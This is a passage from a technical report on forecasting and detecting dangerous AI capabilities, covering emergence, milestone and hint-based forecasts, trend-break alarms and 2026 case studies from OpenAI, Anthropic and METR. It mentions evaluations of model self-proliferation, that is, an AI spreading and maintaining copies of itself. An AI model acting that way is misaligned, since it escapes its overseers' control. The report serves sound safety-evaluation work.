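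| *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* | Broken power law | Image-classification error; language-task error and loss | Varies, mostly in training data | Most accurate of five forms on 69% of image and 75% of language tasks |

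## Forecasting capabilities that appear suddenly

A developer can extrapolate a score only after it has started to change. If every model so far has scored zero on a dangerous-capability test, the fitted curve is flat and predicts zero for the next model too, however close that model is to success. The developer then needs another measurement that starts to change earlier.

### Why scores stay near zero

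Suppose a model must get all ten steps of an attack right and has the same chance of success at each step. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the attack with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At 90% per step, it completes the attack 35% of the time. An increase of less than a third in the success rate per step therefore raises the success rate for the whole attack about twelvefold.

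| Success per step | Success on all ten steps | Chance that 50 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | almost 0 |

A developer that makes 50 attempts with each model will probably record no successes with the first two models, even though the second is six times more likely to succeed than the first.

Multiple-choice tests hide progress in another way. A model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, so the probability of the right option can rise from 5% to 35% without changing the score if a wrong option stays at 40%.

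A model can also learn a skill abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a theory that models learn in discrete units, each of which may appear suddenly. In this theory, units that matter for more of the training text appear earlier, and the overall loss falls smoothly because it averages over many units, so the individual jumps are not visible in it.

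If a model's score stayed at zero because the task requires a long chain of steps or is marked all-or-nothing, a more sensitive test will reveal gradual progress. It won't help if the model has not begun to learn the skill.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 and LaMDA, an early Google model, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until GPT-3's score jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations and LaMDA's at about 10²³.

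Word in Context is another case in which people misread a flat scaling curve. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with eight times as much compute, and it did clearly better than guessing.

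Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that such jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. If a model's loss per token is ℓ, it gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ). For an answer of n tokens that must all be right, the accuracy is roughly

accuracy = e^(−nℓ)

This is the ten-step example with each token as a step. It treats errors on different tokens as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation. Under that assumption, a smooth fall in loss produces a steep rise in accuracy, especially for long answers.

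"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in capability can result from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. When the score counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With the strict scoring and many more test problems, every model performed above chance. The paper also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, exact match with the correct text and multiple-choice grading.

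Gaps between model sizes can also exaggerate a jump. GPT-3's two largest versions were trained with about 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ operations, a 13-fold difference. A steady rise over that range looks sudden on a chart with no points in between. A developer that tested its models at every fourfold increase in compute would have had at least one result between those two points.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six of their BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores were still near chance, but they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise. Strict marking of the final answer also did not explain why models suddenly became better than chance at the intermediate steps.

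Some sudden jumps in capability still appear when the scoring rule is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, including the probability a model assigned to the right option, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, another exam-style benchmark. Both measures stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The scoring rule explains many of the original cases, but a developer can't assume that it will explain the next one.

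### What the dispute means for a capability threshold

A capability threshold usually concerns the whole task, because somebody who gets nine of ten steps right still has no weapon. The all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blame for apparent jumps is therefore the right scoring for the threshold. A smoother measure can give earlier warning, but the ability to complete the task can still appear suddenly.

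Their argument does show that a score of zero is weak evidence that a model is far from success. It also suggests how to extrapolate. Taking logarithms of the formula gives −log(accuracy) = nℓ, so if the loss follows a power law with no floor, so does −log(accuracy). Krajewski and colleagues fitted this power law directly to test scores.

A rise that looks steep on a chart may still be slow relative to the evaluation interval. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(accuracy) on the ten-step task. A model that succeeds 2.8% of the time would need 57 times as much compute to reach 35%, and four times as much would raise its success rate only to 9.5%.

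However, multiplying average success rates can seriously underestimate the danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time on half of the targets and 50% of the time on the other half. Multiplying the 70% average across ten steps gives a 3% chance of completing the attack. The model would actually complete it on 35% of the easier targets and 0.1% of the harder ones, or 17% overall.

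### Milestones

Evaluators can split a long task into milestones and test each one separately, starting the AI agent at each milestone with the earlier work already done. Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself and keep them running. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reanalyses one of their tasks, which had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues multiplied the four uncertain success rates and put the upper limit of a 97.5% credible interval for the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700.

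Without milestones, roughly the same amount of work would have covered ten attempts at the complete task, and ten failures would have given an upper limit of 28% under the same kind of prior. But the lower figure depends on multiplying the milestone estimates, and an agent that reaches a milestone by itself may be in a different position from the one the evaluators prepared. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates can be lower than the true success rate. The limit also applies to a single attempt. At a rate of 1 in 2,700, somebody who made 2,700 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

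This calculation describes existing models, so it can't be used to forecast models trained with more compute. For that, the developer would have to fit each milestone's success rate against compute, which requires some successes. Forty failures in forty attempts provide no trend. Splitting the task into smaller milestones might provide one, which the developer could extrapolate like any other score, but it would need to backtest the combined forecast as well as the forecast for each milestone.

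### Many attempts

The simplest way to detect a low success rate is to make more attempts. Evaluators need about 105 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the true rate is 2.8%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

Running many attempts is cheap for a short mathematics problem but expensive for a long agent task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, 105 attempts would cost $315,000 to $525,000, and 3,000 attempts would cost at least $9 million.

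Lucky guesses also distort the results. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, in two ways: by average success and by whether any of several attempts succeeded. The two rankings agreed fairly well with five attempts per question (a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) but were almost unrelated with 50 (0.05).

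When small models sometimes succeed, repeated attempts can be used to forecast far ahead. In the earlier backtest on school mathematics, the forecasts extended over a factor of about 100, or 30 with 10,000 attempts per problem. The method can't forecast at all if the developer can't run enough attempts to see a success.

### Fine-tuning on the task

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a small model on a task makes it behave more like a larger one. Its score begins to rise at a higher pretraining loss, that is, earlier in development. More fine-tuning examples move this point earlier still. A developer can measure the shift with different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extrapolate to zero data to predict when a model with no fine-tuning will begin to succeed.

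They describe performance as flat until the loss falls below an emergence point E, after which it rises in a straight line. The emergence point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

The developer fits k, α and c to results from fine-tuned models. It then sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

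To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted it to saved checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 of the correct loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could still forecast successfully.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reach in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
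| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A developer can't know in advance whether its dangerous task will behave like MMLU or like CommonsenseQA, so the lower figure is the safer guide. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a forecast that reaches 1.9 times current compute covers about three and a half months, and one that reaches 4.3 times covers about eight.

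The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous. On the invented scaling curve, lowering the loss from 2.05 to 1.95 takes 1.7 times as much compute, so a forecast could count as successful even if its error used up most of a twofold compute buffer. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1. The forecast is also for the point where a score rises above chance, and a capability threshold should lie somewhat beyond that.

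Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS. All three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored close to zero on it. They used their method to predict that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast because Meta did not train a LLaMA 2 model with more than 70 billion parameters.

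For a dangerous capability, the developer would need hundreds of training examples of the dangerous task or a close proxy, and would have to secure the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned score is also directly useful, because it shows what someone who stole the weights and had similar data could achieve now. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agent tasks that combine many skills.

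### Hints

van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier and leave the model unchanged. They give the model part of a worked solution, without the final answer, and vary how much of it they reveal. Even a model that scores zero unaided may finish a solution that somebody else has half written, and a slightly better model will do so more often.

They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation gives the model the beginning of the solution.
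- Masking gives it the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the weaker model writes its answer.

More help turned out to act much like more compute, so they fitted one formula to both:

S = max(F, B + (T − B) / (1 + e^(−(a log₁₀C + bH + c))))

S is the score, C is the compute and H is the hint level. F is the floor, the score models get before they can do the task, and B and T are the bottom and top of the S-shaped curve. Above the floor, one unit of hint raises the score as much as b/a tenfold increases in compute. Suppose b/a is 4 and a model scores 20% when given half of the solution. Half a unit of hint then has the same effect as two tenfold increases, so a model with 100 times more compute should score 20% with no hint. The developer fits the formula to small models at all hint levels, then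 sets H to zero to forecast the larger model's score.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, the models barely scored on GSM8K until training reached 10²² operations. The researchers fitted the formula, with logit mixing, to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, and forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

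They also compared hints with a two-step forecast, which predicts the loss on the written solutions and then predicts the score from that loss. When they fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models, the forecast stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because near-zero scores don't show at what loss the scores start to rise. Adding results from others' stronger models showed where that happens, though a developer at the frontier would have no such results to add. Even with them, small errors in the forecast loss caused large errors in the score.

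Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, the ordinary curve predicted a score of almost 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the average of the masking and truncation forecasts was off by 3 points.

Hints are useful for forecasting only if the model has to use its own skill to benefit from them. In a control experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer with the correct one. All the models that scored zero unaided then got the same results as each other at each hint level, so the forecasts were useless.

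With a teacher, the Delphi result supports a reach of about 1,000, but only for one school mathematics benchmark. Without a teacher, beyond a distance of 10, the masking forecasts were much too low and the truncation forecasts were much too high. The average of the two forecasts did well because their errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another test. Ten is therefore a better estimate of the reach without a teacher, and it still exceeds the largest published buffer, which is sixfold.

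At the frontier, the teacher could be an existing model with the full solution in its prompt. The researchers tried this with teachers from the same family as the models under test, and most of the forecasts were poor. They did not test hints on any dangerous capability. For agent tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. If no model has succeeded, a human expert would have to provide that attempt.

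### Rare behaviours in deployment

A model may do something dangerous so rarely that a test of a few thousand queries misses it, even though millions of users will eventually trigger it. Barez and colleagues describe a method that Jones and colleagues published in 2025 for this case. Evaluators estimate the probability that each query in a small sample produces the behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers.

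In an invented example, the highest probability that any single query produces a given behaviour is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If the trend holds, the highest probability among ten million queries will be one in ten. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to as many as 1,000 times more queries, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

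All of those queries go to the same model, so the method does not forecast what models trained with more compute will do. A developer could repeat the estimate for successive models and fit the results against compute. The estimate would change long before an ordinary test shows a success, but the developer would have to backtest this second extrapolation separately.

### Precursors during a training run

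Some skills depend on a component that forms inside the network before the skill appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests whether such a component can provide a warning during training for one skill, induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared once, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Induction relies on a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token.

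The study trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language. The models differed only in their random starting conditions, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In the median run, an alarm based on the precursor went off 975 steps before induction appeared. Runs where this alarm went off earlier also tended to develop induction earlier, with a correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but went off only 50 steps before induction appeared.

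A forecast interval about 300 steps wide, calibrated on half of the runs, contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. The rule was then tested blind on new runs, with every number fixed before they began. It was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different language.

The precursor alarm did not go off in any run where induction was prevented by removing repetition from the training text or by using a single layer. But in a language where looking back at the previous token was useful even without induction, it went off in all 10 runs that never developed induction. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early change in the model's behaviour.

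The 975-step lead was also specific to the original settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, more than doubled the lead. Across 80 runs, a ratio worked better than a fixed lead, with the skill appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. This rule passed its own blind test in all five runs.

Compute within a run is proportional to the number of steps, so the method has a reach of about 1.2. That is too short for scheduling full rounds of evaluation, but a developer could use the precursor as an alarm to pause a run and test the model. The study also found that the precursor appeared before the skill in public models with up to about a billion parameters, but their saved checkpoints are too far apart to measure accurately how much earlier it appeared.

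Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, because researchers chose the signal after seeing the skill appear. This study is a valuable exception because its tests were blind, but it covers only one simple skill.

### From small models to the frontier

| Method | Reach in compute | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | None shown | Some successes at each milestone |
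| Many attempts | About 100 times | At least rare successes by small models |
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Training examples of the task |
| Hints with a teacher | About 1,000 times on one benchmark | Worked solutions and a suitable teacher |
| Hints without a teacher | About 10 times | Worked solutions |
| Rare behaviours | None; covers more queries to the same model | A probability for each query |
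| Precursor in a run | About 1.2 times | A known precursor |

The largest model in the Delphi series used 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold for frontier models in California's law. The gap matters less if a developer applies a method to its own recent models, because it then needs a reach of only two to six. The developer can reuse the procedure from the small models but has to measure the constants again, as the change in the precursor's lead shows.

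Remeasuring them at the frontier will be harder, because developers seldom train the same large model twice. For most sizes of Delphi model, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs with different random starting conditions. Their forecasts with a teacher then had a mean error of 3.3 points across all the cutoffs they tried, compared with 10.2 points when they used one run at each size. A frontier developer should expect an error closer to 10.2 points, which is about half of the 20-point gap between the hypothetical company's two thresholds.

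Reinforcement learning also makes forecasting harder. Snell and colleagues forecast from pretraining loss, which was almost identical for GPT-4o and o3, so their method would have missed the difference between the two. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints on models that had finished training, but each family had only five or six sizes, and only Delphi was designed as a series with a consistent recipe.

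The evidence supports using fine-tuning to forecast capabilities over intervals of less than a doubling of compute, unless the developer has shown that it predicts further ahead on a similar task. Hints could justify a longer interval, but they first need to be tested on tasks that measure dangerous capabilities. Developers could do this now with cybersecurity challenges that their current models solve and their older models failed. An ordinary backtest can't extrapolate from the older models' scores of zero, but with hints those models may score high enough to show whether the developer could have predicted the current models' success.

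## Detecting a change in trend between evaluations

In the hypothetical company's timeline, the slope tripled two months after a round of tests. The company learned of it two and a half months later, when the next round's results arrived. Cheap tests between rounds could have given an earlier warning.

### Setting an alarm

Before a training run starts, the developer records forecasts for a few quick measurements at set checkpoints, such as the pretraining loss and the score on a short automated benchmark, with an interval around each forecast. If a result falls outside its interval on the dangerous side, the developer starts a full round of evaluations early. The developer has to record the forecasts in advance because, after a surprising result, somebody can nearly always find a formula that would have predicted it.

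A curve fitted to finished models doesn't give the right forecast for a checkpoint, so the developer should compare each checkpoint with the same stage of earlier runs that used the same learning-rate schedule. Once reinforcement learning begins, loss is no longer informative, so the developer needs short tests of skill instead.

Suppose the company runs a cheap version of its test every month, and random error gives the result a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecast for month 3 is 47.5 points, but the break in the trend has raised the true score to 52.5. The company must choose how far above the forecast a result has to be to trigger an alarm.

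| Alarm line, points above forecast | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a break | Chance of an alarm at month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 93% |
| 4 | 24% | 69% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 31% |

A false alarm makes the company run an unnecessary round of evaluations, while a missed alarm leaves it relying on a forecast that has already failed. With the line at 6 points, the company would probably miss the break at month 3 and find it only in the scheduled round. With the line at 2 points, it would run extra rounds almost every year, and its staff might stop taking the alarms seriously. Four points is a reasonable compromise, since one unnecessary round every few years is a small burden compared with the harm the tests are meant to prevent.

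If the alarm comes at month 3, the results of the full round arrive at month 3.5, when the model scores 56, so the company can halt development before the model reaches the capability threshold of 60. In the original timeline, the results came at month 4.5, when the score was 64. If the company does not halt development, the alarm helps much less, because the model still crosses the threshold at month 4 and safeguards are ready at month 6.5 instead of 7.5.

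### Adding up small deviations

A rule that tests each result separately misses a run of small deviations in the same direction. Statisticians in manufacturing have long used a cumulative sum to catch such runs. The developer expresses each deviation in standard deviations, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative. The developer raises an alarm when the total passes 5.

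With independent, normally distributed errors, this cumulative rule gives a false alarm about once in 930 checks, compared with about once in 740 for a rule triggered by a single deviation of 3 standard deviations. If all results shift by 1 standard deviation, the cumulative rule takes about 10 checks on average to detect the change, compared with 44 for the single-check rule.

After a break in slope, the deviation keeps growing, and the cumulative rule's advantage depends on how fast it grows. If it grows by 0.2 standard deviations per check, and we ignore noise, the cumulative rule triggers at the 10th check and the single-check rule at the 15th. If it grows by 0.5 per check, both trigger at the 6th. The cumulative rule is therefore most useful when the deviation grows slowly.

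Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, though. If a run starts slightly ahead of its forecast by chance, it will probably stay ahead, and the cumulative sum will count the same luck again at every checkpoint. A developer should measure how strongly forecast errors persisted within its past runs and raise the alarm line accordingly, or include only one deviation per run in the sum.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

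The clearest recent break is in the series of 13 losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight segments to the loss by release date. They left out a further OpenAI model that was unreleased. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

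If a developer raises the alarm when the loss is a distance d below the forecast, and the slope has changed by Δ, the delay is

delay = d / Δ

Here Δ is 0.156 − 0.022 = 0.134 a year. With an alarm line of 0.02, the delay is 0.149 years, or about 1.8 months.

That figure assumes somebody measures the loss continuously and without error. OpenAI's series contains 13 models over roughly four years, or one every four months on average. If the loss crossed the alarm line just after one model, an observer who measured only finished models would wait for the next, and the delay could approach six months. Measuring checkpoints within a run would shorten the wait.

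The size of the break is also uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR estimates a fourfold to tenfold acceleration, depending on how it fits the trend. If the old slope stays at 0.022, the delay is 3.6 months for a fourfold acceleration and 1.2 months for a tenfold one.

An alarm threshold of 0.02 would have worked badly on the earliest models. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, so any trend line that falls by 0.022 a year is off by at least 0.029 for at least one of them.

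It is also easier to date a break afterwards than to notice it at the time. Cotra and Denain had the models from the nine months after February. A developer in March would have had only one or two, and two segments always fit a series at least as well as one line, even when there is no break. To test whether a better fit is evidence of a break, the developer can generate many artificial series from a single line with realistic noise, fit two segments to each, and count how often the fit improves by at least as much as it did on the real data.

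### Why the loss fell faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing power that had been accumulating in the meantime. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

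If gw is right, the steep slope may not last, because a backlog runs out. A slowdown would affect the next forecast, but it would not have made the 2026 models any weaker.

Part of the shape could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since the held-out dataset is small. A developer can check with little effort by remeasuring all its old models on a second dataset. If the break appears only in the first dataset, that dataset is probably the cause.

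The chart can't show whether the scaling curve itself has broken, because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training operations on that axis. Suppose the loss falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of effective compute. If effective compute grew 1.5-fold a year before February 2026 and 18-fold a year afterwards, the loss would fall about seven times faster after that date with no change in the scaling curve. These growth rates are invented, but they fit gw's account of a long stall followed by a rapid scale-up.

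The difference determines what the developer has to correct. At 1.5-fold growth a year, a fourfold buffer lasts 41 months, and at 18-fold growth it lasts less than six. After February, a company that spaced its rounds by effective compute would automatically have tested seven times as often, while one that spaced them by the calendar would have had to notice the change first. If the loss had instead begun to fall faster per doubling of compute, both companies would have needed a new forecast. Outsiders can't tell which happened without OpenAI's compute figures.

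### Series that disagree

The Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up along with OpenAI's loss in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR's own index, the MCI, shows no matching break either. In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use in different proportions over time, and both indices let a model write as many tokens as are useful.

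This would explain why OpenAI's scores rose quickly while its loss was almost flat, and why they didn't accelerate again when the loss began to fall. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. One could test it by measuring successive models with a small, fixed limit on output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss more closely.

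After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss, METR added that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. An alarm compares a result with the developer's own forecast, so the same new slope can depart sharply from the forecast at one company and be close to it at another.

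A developer should therefore start an early evaluation if either the loss or a capability score leaves its interval. An alarm that required both would have missed OpenAI's break in 2026 and the earlier acceleration from reinforcement learning. Watching both series adds few false alarms. If each has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm at any check, the chance of at least one is at most 4.6%.

A change in trend can appear in some capability measures but not others. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in three of four measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. A developer whose only inexpensive test resembled WeirdML would have seen no acceleration.

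### Claude Mythos Preview

A sudden high score can mean that one model is exceptionally strong or that all later models will improve faster. Anthropic faced this ambiguity in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new tier of models above its Opus series.

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on its version of the capabilities index. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only 1.0 point above the same line, within the error of the trend.

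Anthropic also estimated how much the slope had changed, but the estimate depended heavily on where it put the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. In the second case, the new slope is calculated from two models released two months apart, so an error of 1 point in either score changes it by about 6 points a year.

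Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so although it appeared in April to show that the old trend had resumed, it provided little evidence of how fast Anthropic's strongest models were improving. After an alarm, a developer should wait for the next frontier model, or compare each model only with its predecessors in the same tier, rather than relax because a smaller model fits the old trend.

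Data from more models favoured a lasting change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the trend jumped once at Mythos and then continued at the same slope. METR later added Anthropic's unreleased models to the plot, which ruled out that explanation and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

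A step and a steeper slope can occur together. In another LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the same scores quite well. dprkay also infers that in each of two pairs of models on METR's chart, both are versions of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, a rough guide to how far a score can move without a new base model.

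For the next evaluation, the hypothetical company doesn't need to settle whether the change was a step or a new slope. A five-month step would have used up most of its eight-month buffer at once, whatever the slope did afterwards. The distinction matters when the company sets the interval after that evaluation. If the change was a step, the company moves the forecast up and keeps the old slope, but if the slope has changed, it also has to shorten the interval.

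### One company's trend and everyone's

According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the public capabilities index has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The frontier includes only the best models at the time, so it can hide trends at individual companies. The LessWrong blogger nostalgebraist analyzed the companies separately and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when it too became about twice as steep.

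nostalgebraist suspects that the two breaks have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. On that reading, each company sped up once, and the industry's pace has not doubled twice. The data for each company are sparse, so this is a plausible pattern more than an established one. It still gives a developer a reason to watch competitors. A method that bent another company's curve may bend its own when it adopts it, and the developer can widen its interval before that happens.

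### Task time horizons

METR's time-horizon series shows how long it can take to confirm a change in trend. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted at the time that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. The January 2026 update confirmed the drop, with a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models.

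METR therefore suspected the break for ten months before it had enough data to be confident. In ten months, a horizon that doubles every three and a half months grows sevenfold, while the old trend predicts growth of 2.7 times. A developer that kept the old forecast until METR was confident would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of 2.7. Six data points justified testing early, although they were too few to establish a new trend.

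The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people. Such an error would shift all the models together without changing the slope, so it would not trigger an alarm. However, METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

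According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also measures some models late and skips others because its capacity is limited. That is acceptable in a public record of progress, but in an alarm system every skipped model adds to the delay in detecting a change in trend.

### Tests near their ceiling

A break in the trend can go unnoticed when a test has become too easy. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

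The S-shaped curve from the capabilities index shows the effect. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a steepness of 1, and a model's ability has risen by 1 unit in each interval. A break then doubles the rise per interval to 2 units.

| Score before the break | Next score, old trend | Next score, after the break | Difference in questions | Random error in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 30 | 6 |
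| 95% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 2 | 2 |

In the middle of the range, the break moves the score by about five times the random error. Near the top, an equally large break moves it by only two questions, which is no more than the random error, and two mistakes in the answer key would hide it.

Time horizons have the same limit when models can do nearly all the available tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. With the old collection, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4.4 times the central estimate, equal to seven and a half months of growth at a doubling time of three and a half months. The larger collection reduced this to 2.3 times, which is still more than four months of growth.

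A developer should prepare a harder test while its models still fail a good share of the current one, and run both tests on the same models for a while. Without that overlap, the developer couldn't tell whether a break in the trend was real or came from switching tests.

### How soon Anthropic recognised its acceleration

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep out information that could speed up other developers.

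According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

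The confidence interval is narrower than the range across methods because it reflects only the noise within one analysis. The range across methods is the better guide for an alarm, and its lower end is close to no change. METR was appropriately loose in its own summary, where it said it would not be surprised by a value of 1.3 or 3.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less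 than two".

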